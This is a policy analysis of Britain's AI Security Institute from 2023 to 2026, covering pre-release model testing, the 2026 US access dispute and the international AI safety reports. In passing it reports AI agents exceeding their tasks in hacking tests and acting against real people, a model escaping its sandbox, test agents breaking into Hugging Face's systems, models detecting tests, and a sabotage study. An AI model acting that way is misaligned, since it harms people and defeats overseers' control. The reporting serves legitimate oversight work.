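The Institute has measured the last of these problems. Testers normally cap the computing power an agent may use, because long runs cost money. When researchers raised the caps, agents solved harder tasks and the field's apparent rate of progress changed, according to the AI Security Institute's summary. The Institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An attacker with plenty of money may therefore get more out of a model than a government tester with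 a fixed budget. The finding also casts some doubt on the Institute's estimate that the length of hacking tasks agents can complete doubles every eight months, since that figure could depend partly on the cap testers chose.

The Institute's researchers also get no information about how companies train their models, so they have to judge the models mostly from their behaviour. The Institute warned in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, and models now often suspect they are being tested.

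In August 2026 the Institute reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task in a small number of runs of a hacking evaluation and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and reviewed their design, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of the work.

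The Institute deserves credit for publishing the incident and stopping, but the incident was still an embarrassing failure for a body whose job is to show companies how to handle dangerous models. Restricting the agent's internet access makes the test safer, but it also makes the agent less like the attacker it is supposed to imitate, so the test is more likely to underestimate what the model can do.

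### Influence without power

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the Institute "highly effective", citing the dozens of weaknesses it found in models before release, the spread of its software and the specialists it brought into government. These are good signs, but they mostly measure activity. It matters more whether companies or ministers act differently because of what the Institute finds.

There is some evidence that companies act on the institute's findings. Davies said that developers try to fix the problems his team reports and then tell the team what they have done. Safeguards now take longer to break, which fits his account, although companies also employ their own red teams and would have made some of the improvements anyway. No published figure shows that a company delayed or cancelled a model because of the institute's findings.

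The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, contains the most serious criticism. The committee called the Institute's work "invaluable" but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, it wrote, does not guarantee that companies will share new models, disclose incidents or act when they and the Institute disagree about safety. The last of these matters most, because if the Institute thinks a model's safeguards are too weak and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to strengthen them.

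Labour ministers have several times declined to change this. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the Institute statutory powers. The junior technology minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use. Her answer repeated the 2023 white paper's argument and left the same gap for general-purpose models. Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, faced a similar question that October and stressed the Institute's role in scientific research.

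In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told ministers that the Institute's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Dodds was a little hard on the Institute, which concentrates on dangers such as weapons and hacking and had no power to block the release. But her example shows that a country can have an excellent testing body and still be unable to keep a harmful product off the market.

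The Institute does not want to become the regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and would rather help the industry agree on good practice. There is a reasonable case for this, since engineers may speak more openly to a partner than to an official who can fine them, and the Institute's researchers can publish an awkward result without starting a legal dispute. But because the Institute depends on companies' goodwill, it also has a reason not to upset them.

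The MPs answered that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks to accept, and the Institute should supply the evidence. Britain already divides the work this way in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates why aircraft crash and makes recommendations, and the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. For frontier AI, the Institute does the investigating, but Britain has no equivalent of the Civil Aviation Authority.

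## The promise of testing before release and how it was kept, 2023 to 2026

The Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, and no British law requires developers to do so. Its access depends on what companies promised around the time of the Bletchley summit, and on how they and the American government have treated those promises since.

### What the companies promised in 2023

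On 27 October 2023, five days before the summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published company safety policies at Britain's request. Anthropic, for example, promised to sort its models into safety levels and to tighten its security and safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The government published its own guide to good practice the same day, so readers could compare the policies with it. The policies made it easier to notice if a company broke a commitment, but each company had written its own policy and could change it. According to the UK government's chair's summary, participants at Bletchley urged all frontier developers to develop such policies further and publish them.

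The testing statement followed on 2 November. It came from the smaller second-day meeting, whose published list of participants did not include China. The UK government named ten companies and business units in the statement: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral, a French developer, was the only one of the ten without an American owner. Neither Mistral nor xAI had been among the seven companies that published policies the week before.

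Britain published the testing statement and the chair's summary on the same day, but the two texts describe the agreement quite differently.

| Question | Chair's summary | Testing statement |
|---|---|---|
| What did the participants agree? | "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released" | That governments and developers should work together on testing |
| Which models is each government responsible for? | Not specified | Models "developed within their countries" |
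| What do governments do? | Lead the testing, partly through AI safety institutes | See that outside evaluations take place |
| When do the tests happen? | Before release | Before and after release |
| What do companies do? | Support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models | Devise and run safety tests, and fix weaknesses |

The boldest wording comes from the opening of the chair's summary, Britain's own account of the meeting. Further down, officials described the companies' part more cautiously. A company only had to support independent testing of "the next iteration" of its models, which it could arguably do by hiring a private firm to examine one of them. Officials also wrote that Britain welcomed commitments from companies to let the Institute test models before release, but they did not say which companies had made them or in what terms.

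The phrase "developed within their countries" mattered most in the long run, because American companies built nearly all the leading models. Under the testing statement, the American government would ensure that someone outside the company evaluated a model built in the United States. It would work with other governments "as appropriate", and would plan to share the results with countries where the company was going to release the model, if it could do so safely. The governments added that each country was still responsible for protecting its own citizens from models in use there. Britain therefore had a good reason to ask for an American model that many of its people would use, but no right to receive it.

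Britain would take the lead on models built in London, chiefly Google DeepMind's. The governments did not explain what should happen when teams in London and California build a model together.

Someone who read only the opening of the chair's summary could think the Institute had a claim to test every important new model. But the testing statement could support the reply that these were American models and that the United States should look at them first, and American officials argued almost exactly that in 2026.

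### From complaints to regular testing, 2024 to mid-2026

The Institute's first milestone was to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the Institute found a problem. In April Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the Institute test them first, and that Anthropic had done the same in March. Only Google DeepMind had given the Institute anything close to early access.

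Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice, and that Anthropic was working with the Institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

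Clark had a point, because developers often change a model until shortly before release. A tester may therefore spend weeks on a version that nobody will use. A company also has to be sure that the tester won't let the model leak. The Institute was only six months old and could hope to solve such problems with practice. Clegg's answer was more worrying for Britain, because the Institute could not overcome it by getting better at testing. His answer was also consistent with the testing statement, which gave the American government the lead on American models.

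It is hard to say whether any company had broken a promise, because the published commitments were vague and no official document lists what each company told British ministers in private. But the companies had clearly not done what the opening of the chair's summary described.

Matters improved in June 2024, when Anthropic gave the Institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release, and the Institute shared the results with its American counterpart. In August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then carried out their first joint pre-release test, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October. In their summary, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, they wrote that they had limited time for the work. They published their technical report on 19 November,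 four weeks after the model's release. In December they published a similar joint test of OpenAI's o1.

By 2025 such tests had become fairly normal, though companies did not all give the same access. That year the Institute studied whether four models, including an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage research into AI safety. The Institute's researchers could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. If a model does poor work on a safety task, its reasoning may show whether it made a mistake or meant to fail, which is hard to tell from the finished work alone.

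The practice continued in 2026. OpenAI's April safety report on GPT-5.5 has a section on the Institute's tests of the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic let the Institute test its Mythos 5 model with those safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers need this kind of access to measure what a model can do without safeguards, and a company has to trust them a good deal to grant it. Agents took action against real people in nine of the 43 runs in these tests, by Anthropic's count.

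Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore largely come to accept the arrangement that British officials described in 2023. There is less evidence about the other companies in the testing statement. One of them, Inflection, had more or less stopped competing by the spring of 2024, when Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

### The dispute of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the American government began to take more control over who could use the most powerful models. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department worried that people could get round the models' safeguards (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, 2026).

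The United States later lifted the ban, but in July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had started to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' repost, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

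Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the Institute test it first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) called this the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out, but according to Politico the company had also done so in March 2024. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. Outsiders had tested the model, and Anthropic reported in its safety report that an unnamed external partner saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox and read files outside the sandbox.

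*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, explains that Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with extra filters. Fable was already public, so the Institute could examine it as any customer could. It could not see what the model would do without the filters, which matters more if a criminal finds a way past them.

By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same week, on 3 September, after the Institute had tested it. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as "critical", so American officials were evidently not keeping every dangerous model from the British at that point.

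The Financial Times revealed Anthropic's decision, which worried officials in Whitehall and at the Institute, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that some in Britain feared Washington would soon be the only government reviewing frontier models. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the story in the House of Commons on 9 September. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer. He did not mention the withheld model in the reply quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office said that the Institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra.

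On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the Institute new models until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to these models, but it is unclear whether the Institute had tested any of them before release.

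A senior American official told Politico that the United States did this because the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and "because they're American companies". The official said it had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security reason makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is most dangerous in the weeks before defenders fix them. A government may therefore want to start fixing its own networks before anyone else sees the model. But this is a better argument against selling the model abroad than against lending it to about 100 specialists in an allied government, who might find flaws that the Americans had missed. The incident in the Institute's hacking tests that summer might have been a stronger argument for caution, but the official did not mention it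 in the published remarks. The argument about American companies is about who goes first, not about security, and the testing statement of 2023 gives it some support.

Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, had already acknowledged in September that the Institute had not received Anthropic's latest model. He said it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested GPT-6 Astra, as Koopman reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (2026). His statement was accurate, but a good relationship with Anthropic was little help if the White House had asked the company to wait.

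The White House reversed its position within weeks, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the Institute early access. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), called this a softer American stance on international AI safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

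*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change. Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent meeting of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. He told Bloomberg on 12 October that he was "very confident" the Institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes both remarks.

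### How long access was missing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, and that the Institute can no longer take it for granted. The 17 days are the time between two newspaper reports, Politico's on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. The White House made its request earlier, on a date nobody has published, and may have withdrawn it a little before the Telegraph found out.

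The gap was much longer for Anthropic's most powerful model, Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report. Counting from the launch understates the gap, because the Institute would normally have had the model for pre-release testing in August.

It is also unclear when the White House first stepped in. Butcher describes a September order that prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had already restricted the model when it launched on 1 September. Either American officials had asked Anthropic to hold back in August or earlier, or Anthropic made the first decision itself and the wider request came later. The official's remark about a policy for "every new frontier model" and Anthropic's statement at the launch that it was coordinating with the government both support the first explanation. Most reports describe a request rather than an order,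 so Anthropic may have had some choice.

The gap in access to OpenAI's new models was shorter. The Institute tested GPT-6 Astra just before 3 September, so it could have lost access for at most 38 days before the reported reversal. It may have missed nothing, depending on what happened with Sol and Luna.

The end of the gap is just as hard to date. On 11 and 12 October the Institute regained permission to receive models, but it could not test anything until a company sent one. The published accounts of what Narayan and the Telegraph said give no date for the next delivery. The Institute appears to have gone without Anthropic's most powerful new model for at least six weeks, and without OpenAI's for between zero and five and a half weeks. It also permanently lost the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release.

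A six-week delay matters more for AI models than for most products. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 and then Opus 5.5 within three weeks, and six weeks is a large part of the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up at hacking.

### Ways to make access firmer

Parliament could pass a law requiring developers to submit frontier models to the Institute before offering them in Britain. Several participants at Bletchley had already suggested that the voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course", and some proposed "gates" that a model would have to pass before release. A law would stop a company from changing its mind about testing, and it would fit the testing statement's clause about protecting citizens.

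However, such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic supplied that model only to American organisations. It could have covered Fable 5.1, and the Institute would then at least have had the same underlying model before the public did. The harder problem would arise if British law required a company to hand over a model and the American government told it not to. The company would probably obey the American government and keep the model out of Britain, and British firms and researchers would lose a useful tool.

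A treaty would deal more directly with what went wrong in 2026, because the main obstacle that year was a government. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called that September for a treaty between many countries on the safe development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An agreement between Britain and the United States alone would be quicker and could be much narrower. It might, for example, give American officials ten days to look at a new model before the Institute receives it.

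But the United States would have to want such an agreement. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and a president who can decide case by case who sees a model has little reason to give up that power. A later president could also withdraw from the agreement.

Britain might settle for the results of American tests instead of access to the models, as the testing statement allows. But it would then depend on the quality and independence of the American testers. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at CAISSI, the American testing centre, to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

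Contracts with individual companies would be easier to get. Anthropic and OpenAI showed they were willing to put access in writing when they signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Both also signed memorandums of understanding with Britain in 2025, though these are not legally binding. A binding contract could settle the details that the 2023 promises left open: which version of a model the company sends, how many weeks the testers get, whether they can read the model's reasoning and whether its safeguards are off. Ministers could make early access a condition of large government purchases, which would give companies something in return.

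This would have helped in April 2024, when the difficulty was that companies were reluctant or did not know what to expect. It would have helped much less in September 2026. No company is likely to sign a contract that obliges it to defy its own government. Its lawyers would insist on an exception for official instructions, which would apply exactly when Britain needed the contract. The British state is also a fairly small customer for companies of this size.

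Cavanaugh and Camilleri prefer to make the Institute useful in more ways, so that it matters even when access is uncertain. They want it to research ways to check claims about AI systems, and tools that identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think other countries may trust its technical work because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also want it to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, particularly for essential services such as power and water, where the government may not want to rely on foreign testers. By their figures, the organisations that have grown up around the Institute and the summit already support 12,500 jobs and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They warn that the Institute should not overstretch its technical staff by taking on too much.

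The Institute's expertise gives companies a reason to share their models with it, and probably explains why Anthropic and OpenAI became more cooperative after 2024. But the Institute already had an excellent reputation in September 2026, and the White House still asked companies to make it wait. Its usefulness may have made that decision easier to reverse, although Narayan credited the reversal to the King's meeting and close work with the Americans. Expertise can more reliably reduce the damage when access fails, because the Institute can still test open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones.

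## The international scientific report, 2023 to 2026

The Institute also provides most of the staff for a second product of the summit, a regular international review of research on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. On 2 November 2023 the countries at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report. Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Participating countries would nominate experts to advise him, and Britain would supply a secretariat. Bengio's team would summarise existing research on frontier AI rather than carry out its own, and would publish before the next summit.

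### How the experts write it

Bengio has more power than the chairs of most international reports. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he chooses the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. The national panel, a mixture of academics and officials, only advises him. China nominated Yi Zeng, who had attended the summit, and the United States nominated an official from its Commerce Department. New Zealand joined the panel though it had not been at Bletchley.

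The writing group had 16 members in 2024 and more than 30 by 2026. Outside specialists read the early drafts. Senior advisers, the national panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society then comment on a full draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The secretariat collects the panel's comments and works with Bengio to find wording that everyone can accept. If they fail, Bengio decides, and a panel member who still disagrees can have the objection printed.

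One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, dissented in the first edition. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on how human rights assessments could reduce risks before anyone builds a system. Neither of the later editions has a separate section for dissent.

The rules also forbid policy recommendations. This makes it easier for governments with very different laws to support the same project, and it protects the scientists from accusations of lobbying. The rule is slightly artificial, because a minister who reads which safeguards work and which fail will have a fair idea of what to require, but the minister is still responsible for the decision.

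### Comparison with the climate panel

Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, said the project was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research (Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025)). *Publication of the International Scientific Report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted a description of the first edition as "the closest thing we've got to an IPCC report for AI".

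The IPCC's reports and the AI report have the same basic purpose, but governments have very different roles in them. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers of each IPCC report line by line and have to agree on the wording. This can take days and gives a reluctant government a chance to weaken a sentence, but a government that has approved the summary can't easily dismiss it later. Each edition of the AI report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments involved. No government approves its text, so a minister who dislikes a finding can ignore it.

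Bengio's team works much faster than the IPCC, which publishes a full assessment every five to eight years. The team produced an interim report six and a half months after the summit, a full report within 15 months and a second full report a year later.

Many governments fund the IPCC through voluntary contributions to a trust fund, whereas the AI report has depended mainly on Britain. A single sponsor can start work quickly, but a change of government or a tight budget in London could end the project.

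### The editions

| Edition | Published | Experts involved | Who nominated the panel | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | General-purpose AI and its main risks |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | The same, in more depth |
| Second report | 3 February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Risks from the most capable systems |

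The totals include panel members and advisers, many of whom commented on drafts but did not write them.

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out just before the Seoul summit. Its experts agreed that AI was improving rapidly by many measures but disagreed about what would happen next, with some expecting a slowdown and others extremely rapid progress. They also agreed that developers understood little about how their own models worked, and that no known method could give strong assurances against harm.

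Officials had planned the full report for the end of 2024, but it appeared the following January, in time for the Paris summit. By then, models were markedly better at tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and many companies were investing in AI agents. The experts had stopped writing on 5 December, but before the report was published, OpenAI announced the test results of a new model, o3, which beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, added a note about these results, saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

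Bengio's team then began publishing shorter updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their risks, including models' growing tendency to detect tests and change their answers. By publication, one performance score had risen above 70 per cent since the experts finished the text, according to PR Newswire. The second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

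The second full report by Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked hackers were already using such systems. The report also warned of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably show how useful or dangerous it will be after release.

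The 2026 edition, which appears to be the latest full one, also looks further ahead. It includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress than today's.

### How the wording on biological weapons changed

When the British discussion paper came out in October 2023, no study had properly compared chatbots with web searches. The interim report, published seven months later, drew on a few studies with mixed results and found "no strong evidence" that the models of the time could help someone develop biological weapons. The studies had tested only whether a model helped people find information, not whether it helped them in a laboratory. Laboratory help matters more, because an attacker has to make the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The report didn't assess chemical, radiological or nuclear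 weapons, because there was too little research.

Bengio was more uneasy in his January 2025 note on o3. He pointed out that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of biological and cyber risks, but said no information yet could confirm or rule out a major new danger from o3.

By October 2025 the main evidence was that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues repeated this finding for novices and for biological and chemical weapons. They wrote that AI systems could supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens, but that it was still difficult to tell how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would hinder an attacker.

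The experts had gone from finding no strong evidence that models help to reporting that developers could not rule it out. Both statements could be true of the same model, but the change suggests that governments should start preparing instead of waiting for better evidence. It is a reasonable change, since a model that can give expert laboratory instructions is more worrying than one that can only summarise a textbook. But a company's decision to add safeguards shows only that it was unsure whether a beginner could have made a weapon. The hardest question from 2024, whether the models help people working in a laboratory, was still largely open in the 2026 summary.

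### Criticisms and replies

The choice of experts is easy to criticise. Britain picked Bengio as chair when he was already worried about losing control of AI, and he picked the writers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's fears, became a senior adviser for the 2025 edition. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with them and thinks such fears are nonsense, is not among the named contributors, though that doesn't prove that Bengio left him out. The team did include sceptics. Arvind Narayanan has advised on all three editions, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor has been one of the writers since 2025. Seoighe's objection to the gloomy tone also shows that a critic could be published.

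Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although they know the most about their own models and do much of the research on safety. He invited them to submit evidence for the next edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among its reviewers. OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026, but Zhipu was no longer among them, and no other Chinese developer had replaced it. The writers can reject a company's comments, which limits the conflict of interest, but they must still rely on company tests for some of their most important evidence.

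Other readers found the conclusions too cautious to be very useful. The Logic's *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* called the interim report "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and summed up its conclusion as being that the field is moving very fast in no clear direction. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers*, Bengio has answered this kind of complaint by saying that scientists need rigour and humility so that governments do not base policy on false claims. This is a good defence of hedged findings, because a government that acted on an exaggerated warning would find it harder to win support for the next one.

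But caution is also risky when the subject changes so quickly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may choose the wrong measures, and one that waits for proof may act too late. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so even its newest evidence was about two months old when it appeared. The short updates help, but readers now have to combine several documents to get a current picture.

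The most serious criticism is that the reports have changed little. It is hard to name a law that a government passed because of them, and the 2026 report found that companies' efforts to manage risks were still mostly voluntary. Before the Delhi summit that February, Yoshua Bengio told *Transformer* that he did not expect treaties from it, but that countries could also coordinate informally. He thought more evidence of danger would make governments more willing to agree, as they had over nuclear weapons.

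The IPCC's history only partly supports that hope. Its first report, in 1990, informed the UN climate convention of 1992, but governments had already decided to negotiate a convention. Bengio's team has had no comparable negotiation to inform. It was also working for a British government that wanted a shared understanding of the risks before it considered legislation. The governments that ordered the research are therefore at least as much to blame for the lack of new laws as the scientists who reviewed it.

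### The American withdrawal and the cost to Britain

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. It had nominated an expert for the first two, and a Commerce Department lawyer, Abby Warren, was still on the panel in July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the list of nominating countries, so the total fell from 30 to 29. The change is easy to miss in some descriptions, which refer to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

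Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final version. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the contents or to international projects of this kind. The Commerce Department did not reply when a reporter asked.

The American departure did little practical damage. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped to write the report, and the leading American companies still reviewed it. No government has to approve the text, so the United States could not hold it up by leaving. The political damage was greater, because one reason for starting the project at Bletchley was to give Washington and Beijing the same account of the dangers, and of the two only China now has a nominee on the panel.

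Britain still bears much of the cost. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat members from the Institute and five from Mila, up from eight and two a year earlier. Its opening pages do not give a budget or name another government as a funder. The UK government (2025) said it would provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home".

### The UN's scientific panel

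The UN's new scientific panel is an obvious candidate to be that home. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, and António Guterres, the secretary-general, announced its 40 members in February 2026. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to RealKM (2026). Guterres said the panel would provide "what's been missing", meaning independent science that every member state could use on an equal footing. This was a little unfair to Bengio's team, which had been publishing independent science for almost two years, but only 30 countries had ever nominated anyone to advise that team, compared with the UN's 193 members.

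Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covered seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety as well as security. The panel also warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence is clear. This is the evidence dilemma from the earlier report, so some of the thinking Britain paid for has reached the UN.

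The two groups had tried to divide the work. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid repeating what the UN panel would do. This brought the project closer to the narrow scope Britain had chosen for the summit, although they kept chapters on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

The division lasted only a few months. On 21 September 2026 the UN panel published its first paper on a single subject, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that three conditions for a loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a goal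 that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it. People stopped the agents, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident was "no assurance" of controlling more capable agents.

This paper showed that the UN panel could respond to an event within months and write about the most dangerous systems, which had been the main reasons for keeping a separate report. The panel also has a fixed audience, as its next annual report will go to a second global dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila.

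There is still a case for keeping both. The Institute's staff support Bengio's team, and in 2026 it could concentrate on the most capable systems, while the UN panel also has to cover farming, schools and culture. A second group of experts might catch the first group's mistakes, though less reliably when the same person leads both. If the countries involved choose the UN as the permanent home, Britain will save money and the work will reach many more governments, but Britain will no longer run the secretariat.

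## Leading on safety abroad without legislating at home, 2023 to July 2024

Britain's rules stopped Yoshua Bengio's team from recommending laws, and Rishi Sunak's government did not yet want to pass any. In his Royal Society speech of 26 October 2023, Sunak warned of weapons built with AI's help and, at the extreme, of losing control of AI altogether, and said that governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". But he announced no binding rules for those companies. When he left office in July 2024, a developer in Britain could still release an extremely powerful model without testing it for these dangers or telling the government about it.

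### Sunak's case for waiting

Sunak called his refusal to rush to regulate "a point of principle", saying his government would always rather encourage innovation than stifle it. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. In answer to a question that day, he added that Britain's approach had historically been the right one, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*.

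Sunak wanted the state to build expertise first and legislate later, and most of what Britain launched at Bletchley fitted that order. Neither the AI Safety Institute nor the Bletchley Declaration needed an Act of Parliament. The Institute would examine models but have no power over their developers. The UK government explained that it would not certify models as safe either, because ministers doubted that existing tests could support such a verdict. In the Declaration, governments resolved to study the risks together and left each country to choose its own rules.

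Ministers did not present the arrangement as permanent. A week after the summit, they told Parliament that a "robust domestic regulatory framework" would support the international agreements. But two days earlier, the King's Speech had set out the government's planned bills for the coming session without including one on AI, as Wired-Gov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) pointed out.

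Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's view of the science "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He said researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and tracing its social and ethical risks. He was right about software that sorts job applications or loan requests, but Sunak had a better case on the newest models, whose capabilities their makers could not predict.

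But Sunak's argument applies only to laws that tell developers how to make a model safe. A government can require a developer to report a model, or to let officials test it, before it understands the model. Such a law would have helped ministers gain the understanding they said they lacked.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, relied more on timing. On 13 December she told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a British law takes about a year to pass and that the next models would arrive within six months. A law would therefore have come too late for the models of early 2024, but it could have been ready for those of 2025, so the delay was a poor reason not to start one. However, Sunak called an election the following May, so a bill that needed a full year would probably have lapsed when Parliament was dissolved.

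Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked for a smaller bill, with one clause creating only the legal duty for regulators that ministers had proposed in the white paper. He wanted to know how that could stifle innovation. Donelan did not really answer, but she implied that ministers were rejecting a small bill because they expected to want a broader one later. She said it would be "very peculiar" to pass a bill on just that aspect of AI, and that every country would have to legislate eventually.

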